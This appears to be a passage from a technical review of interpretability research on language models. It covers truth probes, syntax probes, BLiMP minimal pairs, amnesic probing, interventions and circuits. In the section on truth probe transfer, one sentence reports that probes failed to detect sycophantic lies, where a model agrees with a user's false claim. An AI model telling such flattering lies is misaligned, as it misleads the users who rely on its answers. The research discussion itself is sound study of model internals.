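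Even a perfect score would not rule out a shortcut. "Animal" is a general word whatever it is paired with, so a probe could succeed by detecting separately that the two words are related and that the second is more general. Unrelated pairs such as "dog" and "table" don't test for this. Related pairs that differ in generality but are not in this relation, such as "dog" and "veterinary medicine", would be a better control.

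Cosine similarity between hidden states can't replace a probe here, because the cosine of two vectors is the same in either order. It can also understate how much a reversal matters. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compares the hidden states of words like "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In the middle layers of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the median cosine distance between a word's two hidden states was 0.22, compared with 0.55 for words with two unrelated meanings, such as "bank".

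#### Sparse features

Diera and Scherp then used a sparse autoencoder to look for the information behind the probe's answers. This network rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few of many thousands of features. They selected the features with the largest probe weights for a relation, at most 1% of the total. In Llama, adding these features to unrelated pairs raised the share of those pairs that the probe assigned to the relation by 66 to 79 percentage points, depending on the relation. Removing them from related pairs changed the probe's answer from right to wrong in 35% of cases for hypernyms and 41% for hyponyms. The effects were much smaller in the other two models, and random features had little effect.

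Diera and Scherp infer that hypernymy is spread over more features than hyponymy. But they chose the features by their weight in the probe and measured the effect on that same probe, so a large effect is not surprising. When they replaced the training sentences with the wording "A occurs with B", the probe's average accuracy across layers fell from 72% to 47%, although the best layer still did well.

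### Larger and smaller numbers

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) came closest to the crossed design, using three Llama 2 models. They took 45 numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine and wrote "x is larger than y" for every ordered pair, which gives 45 × 44 = 1,980 statements. They did the same with "smaller than", so every pair of numbers occurs in both orders and both wordings.

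Both wordings are necessary. With "larger than" alone, a probe that reads only the first number could label a statement true whenever that number is in the upper half of the range, and it would be right 76% of the time. A probe that checks whether the first number is larger would always be right without encoding truth, but it would get every "smaller than" statement wrong.

Marks and Tegmark found that, in a model with 13 billion parameters, true and false statements separated along one direction for "larger than" and along the opposite direction for "smaller than". In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds of statement separated along a shared direction. In the 7-billion-parameter model, statements mostly clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

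Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined these probes as part of a method for interpreting probe scores. The floor is the score that simple inputs, such as the text alone, already allow. The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. The result is

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With a ceiling of 0.9, a score of 0.6 is rescaled to 0.67 if the floor is 0, but only 0.25 if the floor is 0.5. If the floor is far below chance, the formula isn't meaningful, so Garg reports the raw scores.

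Probes trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than" scored 0.07 on the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 on the 70-billion-parameter model, where chance is 0.5. A classifier that used only the text scored 0.00, getting everything wrong.

The 0.55 seems to conflict with the shared direction in the larger model, but the two results are compatible. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model can encode truth alongside another feature that agrees with truth on one dataset and contradicts it on another. Suppose that a hidden state has one number for truth and one for whether the first number is larger:

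| Statement | Truth | First is larger | Sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fifty-four is larger than eighty-one | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Eighty-one is smaller than fifty-four | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fifty-four is smaller than eighty-one | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Both numbers predict the label equally well in the first two rows, so a probe trained only on those rows can use either number or both. A probe that adds them is perfect on "larger than" and at chance on "smaller than". A probe trained on all four rows has to use the number for truth.

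Training on both wordings also helped with other topics. In the two larger models, these probes were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. For this transfer, Garg reports 0.97 for the probes and 0.49 for the text alone. Comparing two numbers can't help with a translation, so the probes must have found something that true statements of both kinds have in common. This is the best evidence that hidden states can distinguish true statements from reversed ones by something more general than a rule for one relation.

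However, it covers only part of the question. The false translations contain swapped meanings rather than reversed entities. A model can also compare two numbers as it reads them, but it has to recall which city is the capital of a country.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether their probes only detect probable text. For statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that the largest model gave the text. With "not" added, the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is still the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where the more probable statements tend to be false. A similar check would be useful for reversed statements, because the false version is usually also less probable.

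### Transfer to other kinds of statements

Adding "not" to a statement, like switching to the inverse wording, leaves the entities in place and changes the answer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements about cities and tested them on negated ones, layer by layer. They measured AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and scoring every false statement above every true one gives 0.

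In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were nearly perfect on ordinary statements from layer 4 on. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, as it would be if a probe checked only whether the city and the country belong together. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way also worked on negated statements. Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the variation between true and false statements lies along a direction that changes sign with "not", and how much lies along one that doesn't. The shares were about 38% and 10% at layer 7 and equal at layer 12, and the second direction dominated in later layers. A probe's success with inverse wordings could depend on the layer in the same way, so testing a single layer could be misleading.

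Researchers disagree about how far truth probes transfer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) attributes failures on negated statements mainly to the language model rather than to the probe. But it sets a low bar for success, counting any AUROC above chance (0.5). *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for different question-answering datasets mostly point in very different directions and transfer only between similar datasets. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that models' representations of truth depend on a statement's superficial resemblance to familiar text.

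The results in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) fall between these positions. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well among five kinds of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lies, where a model agrees with a user's false claim. A probe trained on lies told when the situation calls for a false answer had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them. A failed transfer therefore doesn't prove that a model has no general encoding of truth, since the probe may have learned a narrower feature that also fitted its training data.

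*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why a model would form a linear encoding of truth. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, so a model can predict the rest of a text better if it registers whether the text has been accurate so far. The paper's small one-layer transformer learned the facts within a few training steps, and a linear separation of true from false appeared much later. Reversed statements like "France is the capital of Paris" hardly ever occur in ordinary text, so under this mechanism a model would have to generalise to them from other kinds of errors.

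### Irrelevant context

A truth probe's answer also depends on the preceding text. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured this with pairs such as "December is during the winter for New York" and "In New York, days are shortest in December". The first sentence is a premise that supports the second. They also replaced the premise with an unrelated one, or with a version whose letters were random. Neither should affect the answer, so they calculated

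|p(after irrelevant premise) − p(alone)| / |p(after relevant premise) − p(alone)|

where p is the probability that the probe assigns to the second sentence being true. The ideal value is 0. A value of 1 means that irrelevant text moves the probability as much as relevant text does.

For Llama 2 7B, a logistic regression probe trained on statements without premises responded to relevant premises in the right direction. At the layer with the fewest errors, they raised the average probability of supported statements from 0.50 to 0.75 and lowered that of contradicted ones to 0.25. But unrelated premises shifted the probability 0.85 times as much as relevant ones, and random letters shifted it 0.89 times as much. Training the probe on statements with premises reduced these ratios to 0.56 and 0.43.

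The ratio ignores the direction of the change, so irrelevant text may raise the probability as often as it lowers it. Schouten and colleagues conclude that current truth probes don't justify claims about what a model believes. They acknowledge that either the probes or the models could be at fault. In a test with reversed statements, both versions therefore need the same context, and the test should be repeated after unrelated sentences.

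### Swapped objects on a larger scale

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built a much larger truth dataset, with 1.15 million statements from Wikidata. They wanted to use the size of the language model and the number of labelled examples to predict how well a probe will work. In one pair of statements, the television personality Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army (true) or the United States Marine Corps (false). Each false statement takes its object from a true statement about another subject, so the object has the right type.

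They took several precautions against shortcuts:

- They chose 37 relations in which a subject nearly always has only one object, so that a swapped object is almost certainly wrong.
- They removed facts whose subject and object share a word, which would give the answer away.
- They sampled both famous and obscure subjects.
- They kept whole relations out of the training data and used them for testing.

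As a check, Wu and Wei also used a classifier that takes a single statement as input. It reached an AUROC of 0.85 on the test relation for given names and 0.61 on the one for "is a subclass of". For example, one true statement gives Genichi Kawakami's first name as "Gen'ichi", and its false counterpart gives "Angelo". The spelling reveals the answer, but the filter for shared words missed the overlap because of the apostrophe. Wu and Wei kept both relations in the test, so some of the probes' success on them may come from spelling.

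Probe error, which is 1 minus the AUROC, fell steadily with model size. With a million training examples and a probe that reads every layer, it was 0.18 for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.056 for one with 72 billion. For a model with N billion parameters, the error was approximately

0.15 × N^(−0.22)

so doubling the size cuts it by about 14%. This is strong evidence that larger models make more factual information available to probes. It isn't evidence about direction, because the dataset contains no reversed statements. A probe could succeed by detecting that Bruce Darnell and the United States Army belong together, without distinguishing who served in what.

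### Which parts of the design remain untested

No study has run the full crossed design on hidden states. Each of the main studies covers some of its steps:

| Study | Reversed entities | Inverse wording | Entities of one type | Whole relations held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaee and Camacho-Collados | yes | no | some relations | no |
| Diera and Scherp | yes | no, only inverse labels | partly | no |
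| Marks and Tegmark, numbers | yes | yes | yes | only with swapped objects |
| Wu and Wei | no | no | some relations | yes |

Tests of models' answers have gone further in separating order from wording. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) separates the two in a study of the reversal curse. After a model has learned "A is the father of B", it must go from B to A to answer "Who is the father of B?" The question "Who is the son of A?" uses the inverse wording but keeps the original order. However, the experiment doesn't use a truth probe, and recalling a name is a different task from rejecting a reversed statement.

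Much of the missing test could be run on Wu and Wei's data. Their relations include "The father of X is Y" and the inverse wordings "X follows Y" and "X is followed by Y", all of which usually connect entities of the same type. One could reverse the entities in these statements and keep each relation and its inverse on the same side of the train-test split. This would show whether a probe that rejects swapped objects also rejects reversed facts.

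## Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe could pass every step of the crossed design by reading information that the language model never uses. Suppose a hidden state is (0.5, 2), where the second number is positive for singular subjects and negative for plural ones, and later layers use only the first number. A probe that reads the second number would identify singular subjects perfectly, but changing the 2 to −2 would not affect the next word. Such unused information is likely because each layer adds to a hidden state instead of overwriting it.

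Researchers can compare a probe's results with the model's choices, or they can intervene by changing the hidden state and checking whether the choices change. Comparisons are easier to run on many models, but only an intervention tests for cause and effect.

### Minimal pairs as a test of behaviour

The usual measure of grammatical behaviour in English is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, wrote templates for 67 grammatical contrasts, and a program filled each template with words to make 1,000 pairs. The contrasts belong to 12 phenomena, including these:

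| Phenomenon | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. |
| Reflexive pronouns | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. |
| Irregular forms | Aaron broke the unicycle. | Aaron broken the unicycle. |
| Words that need a negative context | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. |

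A model gets a pair of sentences right if it gives the acceptable one a higher probability. The test needs no trained classifier, and the two sentences are closely matched, so differences in length or wording shouldn't decide the result. Individual people chose the expected sentence 88.6% of the time, and GPT-2 chose it 81.5% of the time. A model that only counts sequences of up to five words reached 61.2%, so surface statistics help a little.

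*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the templates for producing implausible sentences with little structural variety. Implausibility is the smaller problem, since it affects both sentences of a pair. The lack of variety matters more, because a model can succeed with a rule that happens to fit the template, such as making the verb agree with the first noun.

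### Better trees and better choices

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether models with more accurate trees also do better on BLiMP. For each of their 32 models, they applied the structural, orthogonal and head-word probes to the acceptable sentences. They then fitted a straight line across the models:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × tree score

The tree score is UUAS for the first two probes and the share of words with the correct head for the third.

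| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model with a UUAS 10 points higher would score about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. The p-value is the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if the two scores were unrelated. None of the three p-values is below the usual limit of 0.05. Adjusted R², which is at most 5% here, estimates how much of the variation between models the line explains. It includes a correction for chance, which can make it slightly negative.

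#### The control probe

Even a strong correlation would have been hard to interpret, because a better model might have better hidden states in general, which would raise both scores. Agarwal and colleagues therefore trained a control probe on a task without syntax. It takes two words with the same part of speech and predicts the distance between their vectors in GloVe, a set of static word vectors. They added its score to the equation:

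BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × tree score + β₂ × control score

If trees matter in themselves, β₁ should remain clearly above zero.

When they analysed each phenomenon separately, they found a significant relation with a tree score only for reflexive pronouns. The structural probe's score explained about 27% of the variation between models (p = 0.019, corrected for the number of tests), and the relation remained significant when they added the control score to the equation. But the control probe wasn't trained on syntax, and its score alone still explained about 30% of the variation on irregular forms (p = 0.009). A single correlation of this size is therefore weak evidence that the trees affect behaviour. For subject-verb agreement, where one would most expect a relation, the slope was slightly negative and not significant.

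#### Critical links

An average over a whole tree includes many links that don't matter for the model's choice between two sentences. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the critical link joins "prints" and "aggravate". For four difficult contrasts, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the structural probe found the critical link and whether the model preferred the acceptable sentence. In three of the four, the two outcomes matched in only 40% to 60% of pairs for most models. Unrelated outcomes could match that often, since a probe and a model that were each right 70% of the time, independently, would match in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of pairs.

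They also compared UUAS between the pairs a model got right and those it got wrong. Only 8 of the 67 contrasts had a significantly higher UUAS for the correct pairs in at least five models.

#### What the null result implies

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that tree probes don't reliably show how much syntax a model has learned. Their results are a good reason not to rank models by UUAS, but they don't show that models make no use of trees. All 32 models could use their trees and still differ in how easily a linear probe can read them. With only 32 models, the data also can't rule out a modest relation between UUAS and syntactic ability.

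The test of critical links has a timing problem. A left-to-right model chooses between "aggravate" and "aggravates" at the word "vase", before it has processed the verb. The probe reads the link partly from the verb's hidden state, which the model computes only afterwards, so a correct link there could come too late to affect the choice. For BERT-type models, the scoring method hides each word in turn, so the choice again depends on a different hidden state from the one the probe reads. The study includes no interventions, which could have tested whether the link affects the choice.

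### Grammaticality probes

The probability a model assigns to a sentence is an imperfect measure of what the model encodes about grammar. Wang and colleagues give the example "The key to the cabinets are on the table", which contains a common mistake. People are still more likely to write it than a correct but unusual sentence about a key too rusty to fit into its keyhole, so a model trained to predict text should give the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability.

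They therefore trained a linear probe to detect grammaticality from hidden states. For the grammatical examples, they took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books. For the ungrammatical ones, they damaged the same sentences in one of three ways:

- They inserted one to five random words ("They had to Krenz do it").
- They deleted one to five words ("They allowed to be credible").
- They shuffled five neighbouring words ("It was of you to make jolly up your mind to come").

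An AI model judged about 94% of a sample of damaged sentences to be ungrammatical. Real mistakes rarely look like these, so the probe has to generalise to do well on other tests. Besides BLiMP, Wang and colleagues used CoLA, a collection of example sentences from linguistics publications, and SyntaxGym, which covers specific constructions. They compared the probe with the model's average log probability per token. These are the approximate ranges for six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters:

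| Test | Probe | Model's own probability |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, choosing within pairs | 80–88% correct | 75–80% correct |
| BLiMP, single sentences | AUROC 0.72–0.79 | AUROC 0.58–0.62 |
| CoLA | AUROC 0.75–0.82 | AUROC 0.64–0.69 |
| SyntaxGym | AUROC 0.58–0.69 | AUROC 0.52–0.54 |

The probe's advantage over probability is largest on single sentences, because comparing sentences in pairs controls for meaning and word choice, which otherwise strongly affect probability. On pairs that differ only in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", probability did better than the probe. The two scores were also only weakly to moderately correlated (0.09 to 0.47), so the probe doesn't simply recover the sentence's probability.

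The probe was trained on English but also worked to some extent in other languages. With Gemma 2 9B, its AUROC on Russian was 0.65, compared with 0.47 for probability.

In all six models, however, probability was more accurate than the probe on reflexive pronouns and on ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out a repeated word. It was right for 82% to 89% of ellipsis pairs, compared with 71% to 78% for the probe. The models' choices must therefore draw on something that this probe misses.

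The hidden states evidently contain information about grammar that sentence probabilities obscure, but the study doesn't test whether the models use it. It might help them predict later text, since a text with one mistake is likely to contain more.

### Erasing a property

If a model uses a property, removing it from the hidden states should make the model's predictions worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT as follows:

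1. Train a linear probe to predict the property, such as each word's part of speech.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses from every hidden state.
3. Train a new probe on the result and repeat, until no probe does noticeably better than always giving the most common label.
4. Let the model predict words from the altered hidden states.

For a single direction w with length 1, step 2 is

h′ = h − (w · h)w

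With h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 2. Subtracting 2w leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with w is 0. A probe that uses only the direction w can no longer distinguish the hidden states.

Any large change to a hidden state might harm the predictions, so Elazar and colleagues also removed equal numbers of random directions. The table shows how often BERT correctly predicted a hidden word, in per cent:

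| Property | Probe accuracy | Unaltered | Property erased | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 84.4 | 57.0 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 78.3 | 57.0 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Type of dependency link | 71.2 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 57.7 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

A probe identifies the start of a phrase about as well as it identifies the 12 parts of speech. But erasing part-of-speech information lowers BERT's score by 24 points, while erasing information about where phrases start lowers it by less than one. In a related test that also included named entities, a probe's accuracy on a property was not reliably related to the effect of erasing that property.

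The result for dependency links is uninformative because the procedure removed almost everything from the hidden states. In the related test, BERT could see the word it had to predict. Erasing the types of dependency link lowered its accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1%, and removing random directions lowered it to 12.3%. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT uses dependency information, but a five-point difference after so large a drop is weak evidence. They also gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. This raised accuracy above 92% for every other property but only to 74% for dependency links, so the erasure had removed other information too.

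The result for phrases doesn't rule out that BERT uses them. The experiment altered only the last layer, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The method also leaves in place any information that a linear probe can't detect.

### Moving a hidden state

Erasure tests only whether predictions get worse. A more specific test changes the value of a property and checks whether the output changes to match. In the example above, the score w · h is 2. Subtracting 4w from h gives (−0.4, −2.2), which has a score of −2. If positive scores mean "singular" and the model uses this direction, it should now give a plural verb a higher probability than a singular one.

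A tree has no single direction to move along. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, therefore kept the probe fixed and repeatedly adjusted the hidden states:

h ← h − η × gradient of the probe's error for the new tree

The gradient shows which small changes to h increase the error, so subtracting it from h brings the probe's output closer to the new tree. The constant η keeps each step small.

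One experiment used ambiguous sentences, each with two legitimate syntax trees. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the blank could be "were", if the woman saw both of them falling, or "was", if "the dog" begins a new clause. Moving BERT's hidden states towards one tree made the matching verb more likely when done with probes for tree distance, but not with the probe for depth in the tree.

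Tucker and colleagues also studied a version of BERT trained to answer questions. They gave it sentences such as "The girl saw the boy with the telescope" and asked who had the telescope. The probes recovered trees well from this model too, but changing the tree didn't change the answers as predicted. Probes can therefore recover the same kind of information from two models when it affects the output of only one.

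*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) applied a similar idea to relative clauses. In a sentence that begins "the skater the officers love", the main verb should agree with "skater", because the verb lies outside the clause "the officers love". The method, AlterRep, alters how the hidden states represent the relative clause and measures which verb form the model predicts. The representation had a causal effect on agreement. A change in the direction that grammar predicts is better evidence that the model uses a representation than a general loss of accuracy, which many kinds of damage could cause.

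### Patching, and how interventions mislead

Patching, which Chen and Chin used to study types of clause, doesn't require a probe. For example, a researcher can run a model on "The key to the cabinet" and insert a hidden state from "The keys to the cabinet". If the model then prefers "are" to "is", it uses information about grammatical number from the inserted state. Chen and Chin's experiment was a partial version of this test, since they measured the effect on a probe's distances rather than on the model's output.

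*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) describes several ways in which interventions can mislead. Researchers often set a neuron to zero, but neurons are seldom exactly zero in normal use, so the model may fail because its internal state is abnormal, even if the neuron was irrelevant to the task. Some neurons also have values up to 20 times as large as others in their layer. A search for large differences in activity tends to find these neurons, and disabling them can harm almost any ability. Replacing a value with its average is less disruptive than setting it to zero. Patching uses values that the model has produced, although inserting them into another sentence can still create an unusual combination.

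Disabling a component shows only that it is necessary. Disabling one that passes on all information about the subject would disrupt subject-verb agreement, even if the component did nothing specific to number. To show that a component is sufficient, researchers have to change the output in a predictable way by changing that component alone. Patching, which replaces a hidden state from one sentence with one from another, has a related weakness. The new state carries over everything that differs between the two sentences, though minimal pairs keep those differences small.

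### A circuit for verb agreement

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used patching to trace how a model makes a verb agree with its subject. They studied Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, using pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". As in the study of role circuits, they selected candidate neurons with a gradient-based score, then tested them by intervention.

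Their measure is the agreement gap G, the average of

log(probability of the first sentence's verb form / probability of the second sentence's verb form)

In the 1-billion model, G was 3.48 for the first sentence of a pair and −3.48 for the second. To test whether a group of components was necessary, the researchers replaced its activity with average values. To test whether it was sufficient, they ran the model on the first sentence and patched in the group's activity from the second:

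necessity = (G₁ − G with averages) / G₁

sufficiency = (G₁ − G with patch) / (G₁ − G₂)

For the final circuit, averaging reduced the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, so the necessity is (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%. Patching changed the gap to −2.29, so the sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29) / 6.96 = 83%.

The circuit consists of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plurals. The head, in layer 13, takes this information to the position where the model predicts the verb, and eight neurons there affect which form it chooses. Yao and colleagues found a single direction in the head's output that had about the same effect as the whole head, while the other 255 dimensions had almost no effect. This direction is much like the kind a linear probe is trained to find, but they found it by its effect on the verb rather than by how well it predicts a label.

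The circuit also worked when a relative clause followed the subject, and on 80 natural examples from Wikipedia, where it was 73% necessary and 82% sufficient. It failed on sentences with an added adverb. The selection involved some manual judgement, and the researchers don't claim to have found the model's complete mechanism.

These results show how the subject's number reaches the verb, but not how the model identifies the subject. In "The key to the cabinet", and in sentences with a relative clause after the subject, the subject is also the first noun, so the head could select it by position. The natural examples make such a simple rule less likely. Sentences like "Near the cats the dog barks", where the first noun is not the subject, would test this directly.

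#### Stable behaviour, changing mechanism

Yao and colleagues also tracked agreement during training. The 1-billion-parameter model chose the right verb for both sentences in 99% of pairs after 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, and in about 95% at the end. But two heads in layer 15 contributed most to this choice early on, and the head in layer 13 contributed most later. In all ten of the smaller models, the three most important heads also differed between early training and the end. The number of subject neurons needed for a given effect fell during training in most of the models.

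Two models with the same BLiMP score could therefore have quite different mechanisms, which is another reason a probe's accuracy might not track behaviour across models.

### Circuits for grammar and for facts

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for ten tasks, including subject-verb agreement and recalling a country's capital, in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each circuit is a set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward networks. To test a circuit, they ran the model but replaced the value of every connection outside the circuit with its value on a contrasting input, such as "Italy" in place of "France". They added connections until the circuit preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. For agreement, this took 0.71% of all connections on average.

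They measured the overlap of two circuits as

connections in both circuits / connections in at least one of them

The median overlap between circuits was 0.11, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about a fifth of their connections. The circuits for agreement and the other grammatical tasks overlapped with one another only slightly more than with those for tasks such as recalling facts. This is evidence against a single, shared region for grammar.

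The researchers also tested how well the circuit for one task could perform another. By this measure, the grammatical tasks did form their own group, most clearly when the researchers built the circuits from whole components or neurons instead of connections. Two circuits can apparently do similar work while sharing few connections.

Hanna and colleagues also included the reverse of the capital task, where the model gets the capital and has to name the country. The circuits for the two directions had an overlap of 0.43, which means that circuits of equal size would share about 60% of their connections. Both directions therefore use many of the same components. This doesn't settle whether the model stores one fact or two for each capital, because each circuit describes 500 examples and a component as large as a feed-forward network can store many separate facts.

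### The wider research record

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models, published up to July 2025. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. Among the 56 that compared layers, the middle layers most often gave the best results, though other layers usually contained some syntactic information too.

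The 85% is the share of studies with positive conclusions, not the accuracy of a model or probe, and it doesn't show how many of those studies ruled out surface statistics as an explanation. Researchers are also more likely to publish positive results. Graichen and colleagues still conclude that the models encode a substantial amount of syntax, which seems reasonable given how many kinds of evidence they reviewed.

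Probes succeeded about equally often on all kinds of syntactic phenomena, but the models' behaviour varied much more. On BLiMP, the models' median accuracy was above 85% for each kind of agreement but below 75% for several phenomena that also depend on meaning, such as the use of words that need a negative context. Graichen and colleagues see this mismatch as further evidence that a successful probe doesn't show how well a model uses what it encodes. The comparison is rough because they classified each probing study only as successful, mixed or unsuccessful, which could hide large differences in accuracy.

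Only 19% of the studies used interventions. English was the only language in 69% of the articles, and BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, or 58% with its variants. Models did worse in languages with fewer digital resources, so the findings for English may not apply to those languages.

The causal evidence is also limited by model size. Hanna and colleagues tested models of only up to 8 billion parameters because their circuit-finding methods needed too much memory and computing power for larger ones.
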